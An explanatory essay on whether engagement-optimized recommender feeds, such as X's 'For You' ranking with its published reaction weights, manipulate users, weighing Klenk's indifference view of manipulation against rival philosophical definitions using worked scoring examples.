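# Do engagement-optimized recommender systems manipulate by ignoring users' reasons?

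## How does an engagement-optimized feed choose what people see?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts, videos or products. Unlike a search engine, it does not need a query. Much of its usefulness comes from this because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, nobody can search for news of an event they do not know has happened. On most social networks the main page is now a feed, a list of items that a recommender system picks for each user and extends as they scroll.

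For commercial reasons, companies mostly tune these feeds for engagement, meaning measured user behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. According to *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025), platforms train their models to maximize quantities that correlate with profit, such as time on the platform, interactions with posts and clicks on advertisements. Critics have charged that such feeds manipulate their users. Judging that charge requires knowing roughly how the feeds work and what manipulation is.

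X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in 2023, again in 2025 and several times in 2026. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 places in the 2025 release where the running code depended on a model, service, list of labels or setting that X had withheld. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. The August 2026 release added an important missing piece, the weights X gives to different kinds of reaction.

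### One request, step by step

In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes what happens when a user opens the feed. The system loads the list of accounts the user follows and the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidates, the posts it might show. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, a model converts the user and each post into long lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer put the number of candidates at about 1,700 in the 2025 version, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August 2026 code, gives a few thousand. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

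Next, a neural network based on the Grok language model from Elon Musk's company xAI estimates, for each remaining candidate, the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions. These include liking, replying to, reposting or sharing the post, opening its photo and following the author, but also marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. The May notes list fifteen such actions, and according to the blog post, the August code makes about sixty predictions. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning that the network learns from past reactions which properties make a post relevant, instead of being told by engineers.

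The scoring formula then turns the predictions into a single number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

P(action) is the predicted probability of that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much a predicted reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. X's judgments of August 2026 included those listed below. Most appear in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, and the figure for viewing time comes from the blog post.

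| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shares the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replies, quotes it or sends it by direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Each expected second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will act, and the formula contains no count of likes or reports that have already come in. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as people began to say after dividing 234 by 0.5, the sizes of the report and like weights. X added a note to this effect the day after the release, explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

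The weights also change often. A reply was worth 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5 in August 2026, according to Li and Gao. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, reports that a version from after 24 November 2026 had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed that of "not interested" to −55.72. The table shows the weights at one point in time, but the formula has so far remained additive.

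X adjusts the summed scores before ordering the feed. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. When several posts share an author, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 percent, and later ones keep at least 25 percent. X may lift one post from a little-known account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. For original posts between people who follow each other, it raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. It also spreads out similar posts. It then keeps 50 posts, runs safety checks on them and shows 35, with advertisements in between. Autoplay, infinite scroll and other interface features can keep the user on X longer, but they are separate from the ranking.

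Finally, the user's response joins the history that the software loads for later requests, so a reply today can alter tomorrow's candidates. The response can also serve as training data. Graff writes that on large platforms, a model generally gets a positive signal when a user stays longer, interacts with more posts or clicks more advertisements, and a negative signal otherwise. In X's design, the network only has to predict well, and the system pursues engagement when it sorts posts by their weighted score. The effect on what the network learns is similar, though. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the model has learned in training that posts which draw many likes, replies and reposts may interest other people too.

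### Two posts and one formula

A small example, with invented numbers throughout, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a platform scores posts like this:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) + 0.05 × expected seconds of viewing

For example, a feed might have two candidate posts for the same user. In Post A, a friend shares news, such as finding a job after a long search. Post B is a provocation from a stranger.

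| | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.03 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.23 |

Post B ranks first with about twice the score of post A, the friend's news, although the user is three times as likely to like post A. Post B would still rank first if comments were removed from the formula, because it also holds the user's attention for longer (0.63 against 0.50). Raising the weight of a like above 10 would put post A first.

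A provocative post doesn't always rank first, and platforms have a good deal of room to decide what does. With the same invented predictions and X's August weights for likes, replies and viewing time, post B leads by 0.363 to 0.132. But if the friend and the user follow each other, X's bonus for replies can apply to post A while the discount for strangers applies to post B. Post A then leads by 0.282 to 0.272. Negative weights can have a larger effect. A predicted 1 percent chance that the user will tap "not interested" lowers a score by 0.43, which is more than post B's total score in either case.

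No term in the formula, in the invented version or in X's, represents why the user would want either post. The user might comment on post B because it raises a question worth arguing about, or because it insults her and she feels she has to respond, and in both cases P(comment) is 0.06. Li and Gao observe that a weighted sum lets any predicted reaction substitute for any other at a fixed rate. In the invented formula, two extra seconds of staring add as much to the score as one extra percentage point in the probability of commenting. "Not interested" comes closest to expressing the user's judgment of the post, but it too enters the formula as the probability of a tap.

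X has one rule that considers how a post gets its reactions. Mick reports that X's spam checks label posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X, a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this penalty was switched on. Even if it is, the rule targets one crude way of seeking reactions and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

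### Reasons, persuasion, coercion, manipulation

In philosophy, a reason is a consideration that counts in favor of doing, believing or feeling something, whether or not anyone notices it. The friend's new job is a reason to congratulate her, even for a user who never sees post A. Many things move people without being reasons for what they do. Someone may send a furious reply at midnight because she slept badly, but her lack of sleep doesn't count in favor of sending it.

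People usually distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation largely by how each one relates to a person's reasons. Suppose a man wants a loan from his sister. He persuades her if he tells her what the money is for and how he will repay it, and lets her weigh that up. He coerces her if he threatens to reveal a secret of hers unless she lends him the money. The threat works because she understands what will happen if she refuses. He manipulates her if he waits until she feels guilty about forgetting his birthday and then asks for the money. He hasn't threatened her and she is free to refuse, but he is relying on guilt that has no bearing on whether the loan is a good idea.

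Beyond clear cases like these, philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which Graff summarizes, a manipulator tries to lead another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from ideals that the manipulator accepts, for instance that beliefs should be true and that desires should respond to reasons. Such accounts require intent, and Graff doubts that anyone can securely attribute intent to a company, its individual employees or an algorithm. He therefore prefers to discuss risks to users' autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. Others, such as Michael Klenk in his indifference view, still use the term "manipulation" but look at how the influencer chose the means.

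The complaint against engagement-optimized feeds is that they pick whatever gets people to engage, regardless of why, so they rank a sound argument and a well-aimed insult by the same standard.

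## What does it mean to influence people while indifferent to their reasons?

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation in a way that closely fits the complaint about feeds. In Klenk's indifference view, people manipulate when they try to influence someone and don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons to that person. Klenk has reworded the definition several times since 2020, and one change makes it much easier to apply to software.

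### Two conditions

Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, proposed in 2020 that a person M aims to manipulate another person S only if

1. M aims to get S to exhibit some behavior b through some method m, and
2. M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons there may be for b.

"Only if" makes both conditions necessary for manipulation but leaves open whether together they are sufficient. The same paper nevertheless calls anyone who meets them manipulative, and its argument that some software manipulates users would fail if they weren't sufficient. In 2021, Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* replaced "only if" with "if and only if", which makes the conditions sufficient too. This version also widened b to whatever M wants S to "do, think, or feel", so an attempt to frighten someone can be manipulative even if M doesn't want them to do anything. The paper's conclusion is more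 cautious and leaves a full list of conditions to later work.

The first condition rules out accidental influence, so someone whose yawn makes the whole room yawn isn't manipulating anyone. "Method" here includes gestures, remarks and even silence, if M stays silent to provoke a reaction.

The second condition concerns how M chose the method. In one of Klenk's examples, a school board wants pupils to eat better, so it displays the healthy food more cleverly in the cafeteria. The pupils have good reasons to eat it, and the board may care a great deal about those reasons. But it didn't choose the display to point out those reasons, so it manipulates the pupils. Pointing out a reason doesn't take a full argument. A friend who says you should stop smoking because all the experts agree that it causes cancer is giving you a reason. Even if you fail to take it in, she isn't manipulating you, because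 it is enough that she meant to convey it. Manipulators can also fail, so the definition covers only manipulative influence and leaves manipulated behavior, the result of successful manipulation, to a separate account.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Liars have to keep track of the truth because they want others to believe something false, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator can be indifferent to people's reasons, without hiding those reasons or steering people against them.

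Another of the 2020 examples fits the definition badly. Daniel won't go to bed, so his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he goes now. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she doesn't mean the promise to show Daniel his reasons for going to bed. Yet the chocolate is a reason to go to bed, and she has just told him about it. Klenk's verdict follows only if we count just the reasons Daniel had before the offer, and the definition doesn't contain that restriction. Threats raise the same difficulty, since someone who makes a threat also creates a reason and tells the other person about it. This matters because Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation that adds force and reduces the victim's agency, whereas the everyday division into persuasion, coercion and manipulation treats the two as separate.

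### Would they have done it anyway?

To make the second condition more concrete, Klenk describes what a typical manipulator is thinking, though not necessarily consciously: I want you to do b, so I do m, and I would have done m even if it hadn't revealed your reasons for b. One can put this as a question about a product. The meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have sent them even if they gave users no reason to be mindful? If so, perhaps because the reminders keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative. (The paper prints "no" as the incriminating answer, but this must be a slip, since it goes on to give maximizing engagement as the explanation.)

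The question is harder to answer for a guilt trip. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Klenk classes this as manipulation, and it probably is if Mike keeps repeating the line because it works. But in Barnhill's story Mike also thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. If he believes a daughter should take her parents' fear into account, and mentions the fear so that she will, he is showing her a reason, even if a weak one. He could say the same things with either motive, so someone listening couldn't tell which one he had.

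Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, retells the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks arguments are the most effective way to win. Klenk holds that she is manipulating the voters, although everything she tells them may be true and relevant.

Klenk's own test doesn't clearly support this. Klenk imagines a trickster who switches to arguments because voters turn out to be rational and fully informed. A speech that revealed no reasons would win none of these voters, so the trickster wouldn't give it. Taken literally, the claim "I would have done it even if it hadn't revealed your reasons" is then false, so by this test the trickster isn't manipulating anyone.

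Klenk's 2020 paper sets a stricter standard, under which software still manipulates if it reveals reasons merely as a means, for instance to win users' trust. Klenk mentions the nutrition app Cronometer, which emails customers that, for example, most people who log at least one activity in their first week keep using the app. Klenk counts this as giving users a reason. But if the app does so only because reasons happen to work best, Klenk would say its aim is to get people to act, not to show them reasons. Read strictly, this standard also makes a manipulator of a doctor who explains a drug's benefits so that her patient will take it, because she too is revealing reasons as a means.

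A better test holds the effect constant. If a catchy jingle would win exactly as many votes as the arguments, the politician wouldn't care which she used. The doctor, one hopes, would rather explain than hypnotize even if both worked equally well. This seems to be the distinction Klenk is after, and it resembles the philosopher Claudia Mills's 1995 remark that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, quotes the remark. Good arguments sometimes hold people's attention, so a platform can't clear itself of Klenk's charge by pointing out that its feed contains many of them.

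### From intention to function

Klenk's 2020 and 2021 wording fits ranking systems less well than people, who have aims and can disregard things. In 2020 Klenk answered that software at least behaves as if it had aims, and that this is enough. The 2024 version avoids the problem by replacing intentions with functions. Klenk now defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why those means were used.

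A "roach motel" is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Its function is to lock customers in, and according to Klenk this function explains the design even if no designer wanted to trap anyone. Klenk applies the same reasoning to Facebook, whose former president Sean Parker admitted that its makers asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Even with this admission, the link between what Parker or the company intended and what influences a particular user is tenuous, so it is safer to ask what the design is for.

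In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a post from the same series, Klenk gives a case in which nobody has bad intentions. A designer who wants a good website runs an automated A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and adopts the one that does better, for instance by selling more. The winner may well contain a dark pattern, a design that exploits visitors. Many people would call this page manipulative, but definitions that require an intention to mislead have trouble counting it as such. The functional version has no such trouble, because the page was adopted for its sales.

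This changes the second condition considerably. Disregard is a state of mind, while the new wording is about how a means came to be selected. That makes the condition easier to apply to software, since outsiders can sometimes inspect a scoring formula. But one then has to know the system's function, and a feed may have several. X's ranking presumably serves both to keep people on the site and to find them posts they would like to see. Klenk admits that the view still needs a fuller description of what revealing reasons involves and a way to detect indifference in practice. One suggestion is to compare the means someone chose with the means they would have chosen to reveal reasons. Klenk also concedes that the view risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

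Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence, but dropped the word because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether their means reveal reasons. In 2020 Klenk distinguished carelessness from negligence, but the chapter comparing manipulation with bullshit calls it "a kind of negligence", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes Klenk's manipulator as negligent. Negligence suggests that somebody has failed in a duty, which conflicts with Klenk's aim of defining manipulation without calling it wrong.

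### What the definition leaves out

Neither condition requires manipulators to hide what they are doing. Klenk describes Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She hadn't planned to have children, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk finds it especially troubling that the advertisements work on her even though she sees through them.

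Manipulation doesn't require deception either. In another of Barnhill's cases, which Klenk also uses, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers like the place more, but says nothing false. Manipulation also doesn't have to cause harm, as the cafeteria shows, and people can be manipulated into doing things they have good reasons to do.

Because the definition requires so little, it covers much of ordinary life. Klenk accepts that it makes very many commercial transactions manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. Klenk doesn't regard this as a serious problem, since the definition is morally neutral. Parents, for example, manipulate small children all the time, often permissibly. But Klenk is still concerned that manipulation usually gives people less opportunity to assess their own reasons, and sees at least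 "a slight blemish" in manipulating someone when persuasion would have worked equally well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to neutral definitions in general. People who call something manipulation usually mean to criticize it, and a neutral definition loses this part of the meaning. The entry also says it is odd to call dressing up for a job interview manipulation. Klenk's definition seems to include this case if the applicant picks the suit for the impression it makes. Because the definition is so broad, a critic who shows that a feed meets both conditions hasn't yet shown that anything is wrong with it, and still has to explain why the feed is worse than dressing up for an interview.

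### Other definitions, and what they would mean for a feed

Other philosophers and legal scholars locate manipulation elsewhere, and someone investigating a feed would need different evidence for each definition.

| Definition | What makes influence manipulative | What to find out about a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means | Why does the system pick this post? |
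| Hidden influence | The person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it | Can users tell how the ranking affects them? |
| Departure from ideals | It leads, or tries to lead, to faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Do users end up misinformed, distracted or needlessly angry, and does anyone intend this? |
| Recklessness | The influencer wants a result and is reckless about how to get it | How much care does the company take over how it holds people's attention? |
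| Lack of deliberation | It doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect | Do users get a chance to think before they react? |

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the definition of manipulation as hidden influence in 2019. On their definition, X arguably made its feed less manipulative when it published its weights in August 2026, at least for users who can easily learn about them. On Klenk's definition, publishing the weights made no difference, because X still picks posts in the same way.

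Klenk argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence puts responsibility in the wrong place. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman is no longer manipulating once the buyer notices the trick, even by pure luck. Victims would also seem partly responsible for preventing manipulation by being more alert, and governments might then educate users when they should be regulating companies. One could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject this weaker version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulation, though both are hard to miss. The idea that manipulation is hidden is still popular in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on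 manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in people's judgment, often covertly.

Under Noggle's 1996 definition, manipulators try to make others fall short of ideals for belief, desire and emotion. The definition also applies to attention. A person's attention falls short when she gives too much of it to something of little relevance to the choice at hand, which is close to what critics say about provocative posts. But the manipulator must be trying to make her fall short of the ideals he himself accepts. Janice's father thinks her guilt is appropriate, so by this definition he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, drops the word "attempt" and adds that the lapse is typically not in the person's interest. An investigator using it would have to look closely at users, because the same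 post may make one needlessly angry and another angry with good cause.

Marcia Baron's view comes closest to Klenk's. In 2014 she described "a combination of intent and recklessness" in which someone wants another person to do something and is reckless about how to achieve it. In 2003 she had treated manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can overdo influence without manipulating, for example by pressing sound arguments on someone who has asked not to hear them. Klenk's definition correctly excludes this case, as long as the person chooses the arguments to show the other person reasons.

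The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an action manipulative to the extent that it "fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". Klenk replies that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings that involve no reflection. Someone who laughs at a friend's video without thinking hasn't necessarily been manipulated. Klenk also objects that "sufficiently" already contains a theory of proper influence, and would prefer to define manipulation before judging it.

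### Critics and newer proposals

Franke (2024) raised the worry that requiring people to reveal reasons to one another seems to promote what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, living in accordance with one's higher self. Berlin had warned that rulers can abuse this ideal by claiming to know people's higher selves better than the people themselves do. Klenk (2024) replies in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* that the indifference view concerns only how people influence one another, not what anyone should believe or want, and that calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether to forbid it. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a regulator enforcing the view would still have to decide what counts as a reason for whom.

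According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. On his view, cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, depending on features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects that the person doesn't want. Klenk, by contrast, holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. If Cohen is right, the sensible question about a feed is how manipulative it is. Sunstein, who proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for the law.

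Two other proposals from 2025 still define manipulation but require more than indifference. Noggle now defines it as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion or a choice against one's own better judgment. Massimo Renzo defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. A ranking system that ignores users' reasons doesn't automatically do either.

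Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever makes people use a platform more. The survey leaves open whether this is manipulation. Manipulation may require an intention, which the algorithm lacks, or technology may manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent such influence. Renzo's definition requires somebody to intend the interference. On Klenk's functional version, the algorithm only has to keep what works without considering whether it reveals reasons to users.

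## Does choosing content by its predicted effect suffice for manipulation?

Klenk thinks it does, at least for software that maximizes engagement, and set out the argument in 2020 in three lines:

1. If software tries to steer people toward some behavior and disregards whether its methods reveal their reasons, it manipulates them.
2. Some software does this to its users.
3. So some software manipulates its users.

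The first line applies Klenk's definition of manipulation to software, so anyone who defines manipulation differently can reject the argument there. For everyone else, the argument depends on the second line, which is a claim about how recommender systems work.

To support it, Klenk borrows a model that Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman published in 2018. They treat the program and the user as players in a repeated game. In each round, the program makes a move, such as recommending a video. The user's response gives the program information about the user and determines the program's payoff, which often depends on the probability of a click. Burr and his coauthors hold that someone who knows the payoff function can work out the program's intentions and beliefs, so Klenk doesn't have to establish what the engineers were thinking.

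In 2020 few researchers had studied what recommender systems or their designers aim at. Klenk inferred from the advertising business of Facebook and Google that they maximize engagement. X's published weights, which reward only predicted reactions, are better evidence, at least about X. But they don't prove indifference to users' reasons, because a person can want a reaction and also want to show others why they should react. Klenk therefore also has to claim that these two aims exclude each other.

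### Does maximizing crowd out everything else?

Klenk writes that "intentions to maximise a given behaviour necessarily crowd out intentions to reveal reasons". If they do so necessarily, one could know this without examining any actual system. In a footnote, Klenk supports the claim by pointing out that nobody can intend both to leave a room and to remain in it.

But someone can want both to get people to do something and to show them why they should. A teacher may want as many pupils as possible to hand in their homework and also want them to see the point of it. The two aims conflict only if she wants the highest number whatever it takes. Then she will bribe the class whenever bribes work better than explanations, and her wish to explain will affect what she does only when explaining works at least as well.

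A more modest claim still holds. If a system ranks posts by a single quantity, no other aim can influence the order except by breaking ties. Suppose two posts have the same score, and one explains a new tax while the other mocks the people who pay it. The formula gives no reason to prefer the explanation. If indifference means having no preference between two equally effective means of influence, a feed that ranks only by predicted engagement counts as indifferent. But this indifference results from how engineers built the system, and they could have built it differently.

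A platform can maximize engagement and still show concern for users' reasons. A video platform could, for example, exclude health videos that don't tell viewers what their advice is based on, then rank the rest by predicted viewing time. Suppose there are three candidates for a user with back pain: a miracle cure (nine minutes), a physiotherapist's explanation (six minutes) and a sound but dull lecture (two minutes). Without the check, the miracle cure would rank first. With it, the physiotherapist's explanation does, because the miracle cure is excluded out of concern for viewers' reasons and the lecture has a shorter predicted viewing time. The platform still maximizes viewing time, but only among the videos that pass the check.

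Klenk's later wording allows for such a system. In 2024, Klenk described YouTube's "watch next" algorithm as "unconstrained" in how it reaches its goal and asked whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice of means. In the back-pain example it does, since it changes which video the user sees first. A check that removed only videos the user would never have reached would not be decisive.

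Real feeds have constraints too, but mostly ones unrelated to users' reasons. X's filters for old or duplicate posts, for example, don't check whether a post gives the user a reason for anything. A company's motive for adopting a constraint may also matter. *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk 2023) classes it as manipulation when companies publish facts about their algorithms merely to satisfy a regulator or make a good impression. By the same logic, a platform that checked health videos only to please advertisers would still be indifferent to its viewers' reasons, even if they saw exactly the same videos as they would on a platform that cared about those reasons. That seems harsh, and Klenk's functional version of the view is more lenient, because one can say that the check serves to keep unsupported advice out, whatever the company hoped to gain from it.

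### Reasons that work

Burr, who commented on the 2020 paper, raised a different objection, that software might do best by giving people reasons, for example because this wins their trust. He had in mind especially what he and his coauthors call trading, in which both sides benefit. Klenk grants this but replies that software is unlikely to reveal reasons as an end in itself. By this strict standard, even Cronometer's emails are manipulative if the app sends them only because they work.

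This reply saves the conclusion, but it makes the claim about crowding out almost trivial. Software built to maximize engagement has engagement as its final end by definition, so nothing it sends could count in its favor. An app that sent only excellent reasons would be as manipulative as one that sent only flattery. Klenk accepts a version of this. On what Klenk calls the narrow reading, an influence is manipulative unless it is an honest attempt to reveal reasons, whether or not it reveals them. Klenk compares this to deception, since a deceiver can accidentally cause someone to believe the truth.

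The comparison fits accidents better than it fits Cronometer. If the email works, it's presumably because it gives people a reason. Someone who always tells the truth because it serves him best may be calculating, but few people would call him a liar.

Klenk also suspects that software cannot aim to reveal reasons because it cannot grasp what reasons are. It may detect that users aged 25 to 30 tend to be interested in travel and to like new experiences, and so predict that a trip will excite one of them, but that is a correlation. Many philosophers think people's reasons don't depend on their desires at all, and those who disagree usually count only considered desires. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), clicks and similar signals correlate poorly with considered desires. If Klenk is right, this alone means that software that steers people can hardly avoid manipulating them.

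That argument proves too much, because it would also make smoke alarms manipulative. A smoke alarm steers people toward the door without grasping that fire is a reason to leave, but its function is to alert them to that reason. If functions can replace intentions, as Klenk has since proposed, software can have the function of revealing reasons without understanding them. The case against engagement-optimized feeds therefore has to rest on what their engineers built them to do.

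### A good reason to watch

It is less clear which behavior the reasons are supposed to support. A man with a dripping tap might see a video in his feed called "Replace a tap washer in five minutes", with a picture of a washer. The title and picture are accurate and give him a good reason to watch. The system chose the video because he would probably watch it, and he does, because he sees that it could help him fix the tap. Has the feed manipulated him?

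Klenk's examples differ on what counts as the target behavior. Writing about YouTube, Klenk asks whether offering someone an extremist video reveals any reasons to watch it. The 2023 article mentions reasons "about whom to vote for, what to buy, or what to believe". A feed relates differently to each of these.

The feed doesn't aim at the man's vote. The score from a formula like X's doesn't depend on how he votes, so if a video changes his mind, that is a side effect, and Klenk's definition excludes accidental influence. (A campaign that pays to place the video does aim at his vote.) The feed does aim to get him to watch, and an accurate title can show him the reason to. Some systems also aim to increase the total time he spends on the platform. He could have a good reason to watch each of twenty videos and still have no good reason to spend the evening on them. The thumbnails can't show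 him whether he has a good reason to stay that long. Klenk's charge is therefore stronger against a system that maximizes the length of his visit than against one that scores each video separately.

Klenk would say that even when a single video has an accurate title, recommending it can still be manipulative, because the system didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the viewer. But if people abandon misleadingly titled videos after a few seconds, a system trained on viewing time will learn to favor accurate titles. The viewer then sees the video partly because its title informs him.

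With a human influencer, we can still distinguish this fact from a purpose. Gorin's politician, who argues well only because good arguments win votes, knows that her arguments inform people but isn't trying to inform them. The distinction is harder to draw for functions. On one common account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the thumping noise is a by-product. By that standard, if accurate titles rise in the feed because they inform viewers, and informed viewers keep watching, then informing viewers is one of their functions. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, counts a "watch next" suggestion as manipulative insofar as revealing reasons is not its function, but revealing reasons arguably is the function of suggesting the tap video.

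Even if we accept that the feed has a single function, engagement, it remains unclear whether the fault lies in the objective, in each recommendation, or in both. Klenk says that people use such a recommender manipulatively and that the system itself might be said to function manipulatively, which points to the objective. But on the narrow reading, each recommendation is also at fault because the objective produced it. This includes the tap video, which a knowledgeable friend would have recommended too.

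Klenk has suggested detecting indifference by asking what a system built to reveal reasons would have picked. If we judged individual recommendations this way, the tap video would pass, but a stranger's provocation probably wouldn't. Because this test compares results, which don't matter on the narrow reading, it is more useful for measuring how serious the manipulation is. If a feed's choices nearly always matched those of a system built to reveal reasons, its objective would still be manipulative in Klenk's sense, but users would lose little by it. Klenk allows for something like this, noting that manipulation would be much less of a problem in a world of omniscient and perfectly rational beings.

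### When the effect explains the influence

In their 2022 chapter "Manipulative Machines", Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson also hold that manipulation doesn't require intentions, but they don't have to call the tap video manipulation. In a blog post on the chapter, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows users of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so it is hard to say that she manipulated anyone, but Pepp and her coauthors say the algorithm did.

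If manipulation requires no intention, though, almost anything might count. They describe a man who is three months sober and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him in a way that bypassed his rational decision-making, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

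They solve this by counting influence as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in that way. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the influence occurred, whereas the algorithm shows the insurrection videos partly because they make people watch more than they would rationally choose to.

Graff applies the condition to a fictional social network called Sharely. Alice sees many photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, and then clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. The software has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. In another version, her friend Brandon happens to message her at the same low moment to invite her to the concert. His message may affect her in the same way, but he would have sent it anyway. The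 condition also covers content chosen because it tends to affect people who are like the target in relevant ways. This matters for feeds because a model that has never shown Alice a concert advertisement can still choose one based on how others reacted.

Selecting content by its predicted effect meets this condition almost by definition, but so does a comedian who keeps the jokes that made earlier audiences laugh. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for manipulation, and the blog post also requires that the influence tend to bypass people's rational decision-making. A critic of a feed therefore has to show that something is wrong with the way its posts affect people, and that this explains why the feed shows those posts.

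Irrational viewing can help explain a ranking even when the algorithm counts only minutes, because the irrational minutes are among those it counts. In the earlier invented example, the stranger's provocation beat the friend's news by 1.23 to 0.60, with a 6 percent chance of a comment and twelve seconds of viewing. Suppose that, after a moment's reflection, the user would have only a 2 percent chance of commenting and would look for four seconds. The provocation would then score 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.43, and the friend's news would come first. In that case, the provocation ranked first because it could make her act against her better judgment. If reflection made little difference, leaving a 5 percent chance of a comment and ten seconds of viewing, the provocation would score 1.03 and still come first. One could still say that her lapse of judgment "partly" explains the ranking, since it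 added 0.20 to the score, but it wouldn't have changed what she saw. Platforms' logs contain only what users did, so the figures for what they would have done on reflection have to come from elsewhere.

The two views agree about the provocation and disagree about cases in which an influencer uses good reasons only because they work:

| Case | Indifference view | Explanatory condition plus bypassing |
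|---|---|---|
| A feed shows the tap video because the man will probably watch it | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if he watches for the reason the title gives him |
| A feed ranks a provocation first because the user will react against her better judgment | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A politician uses sound arguments only because they win votes | Manipulation | Probably not manipulation |
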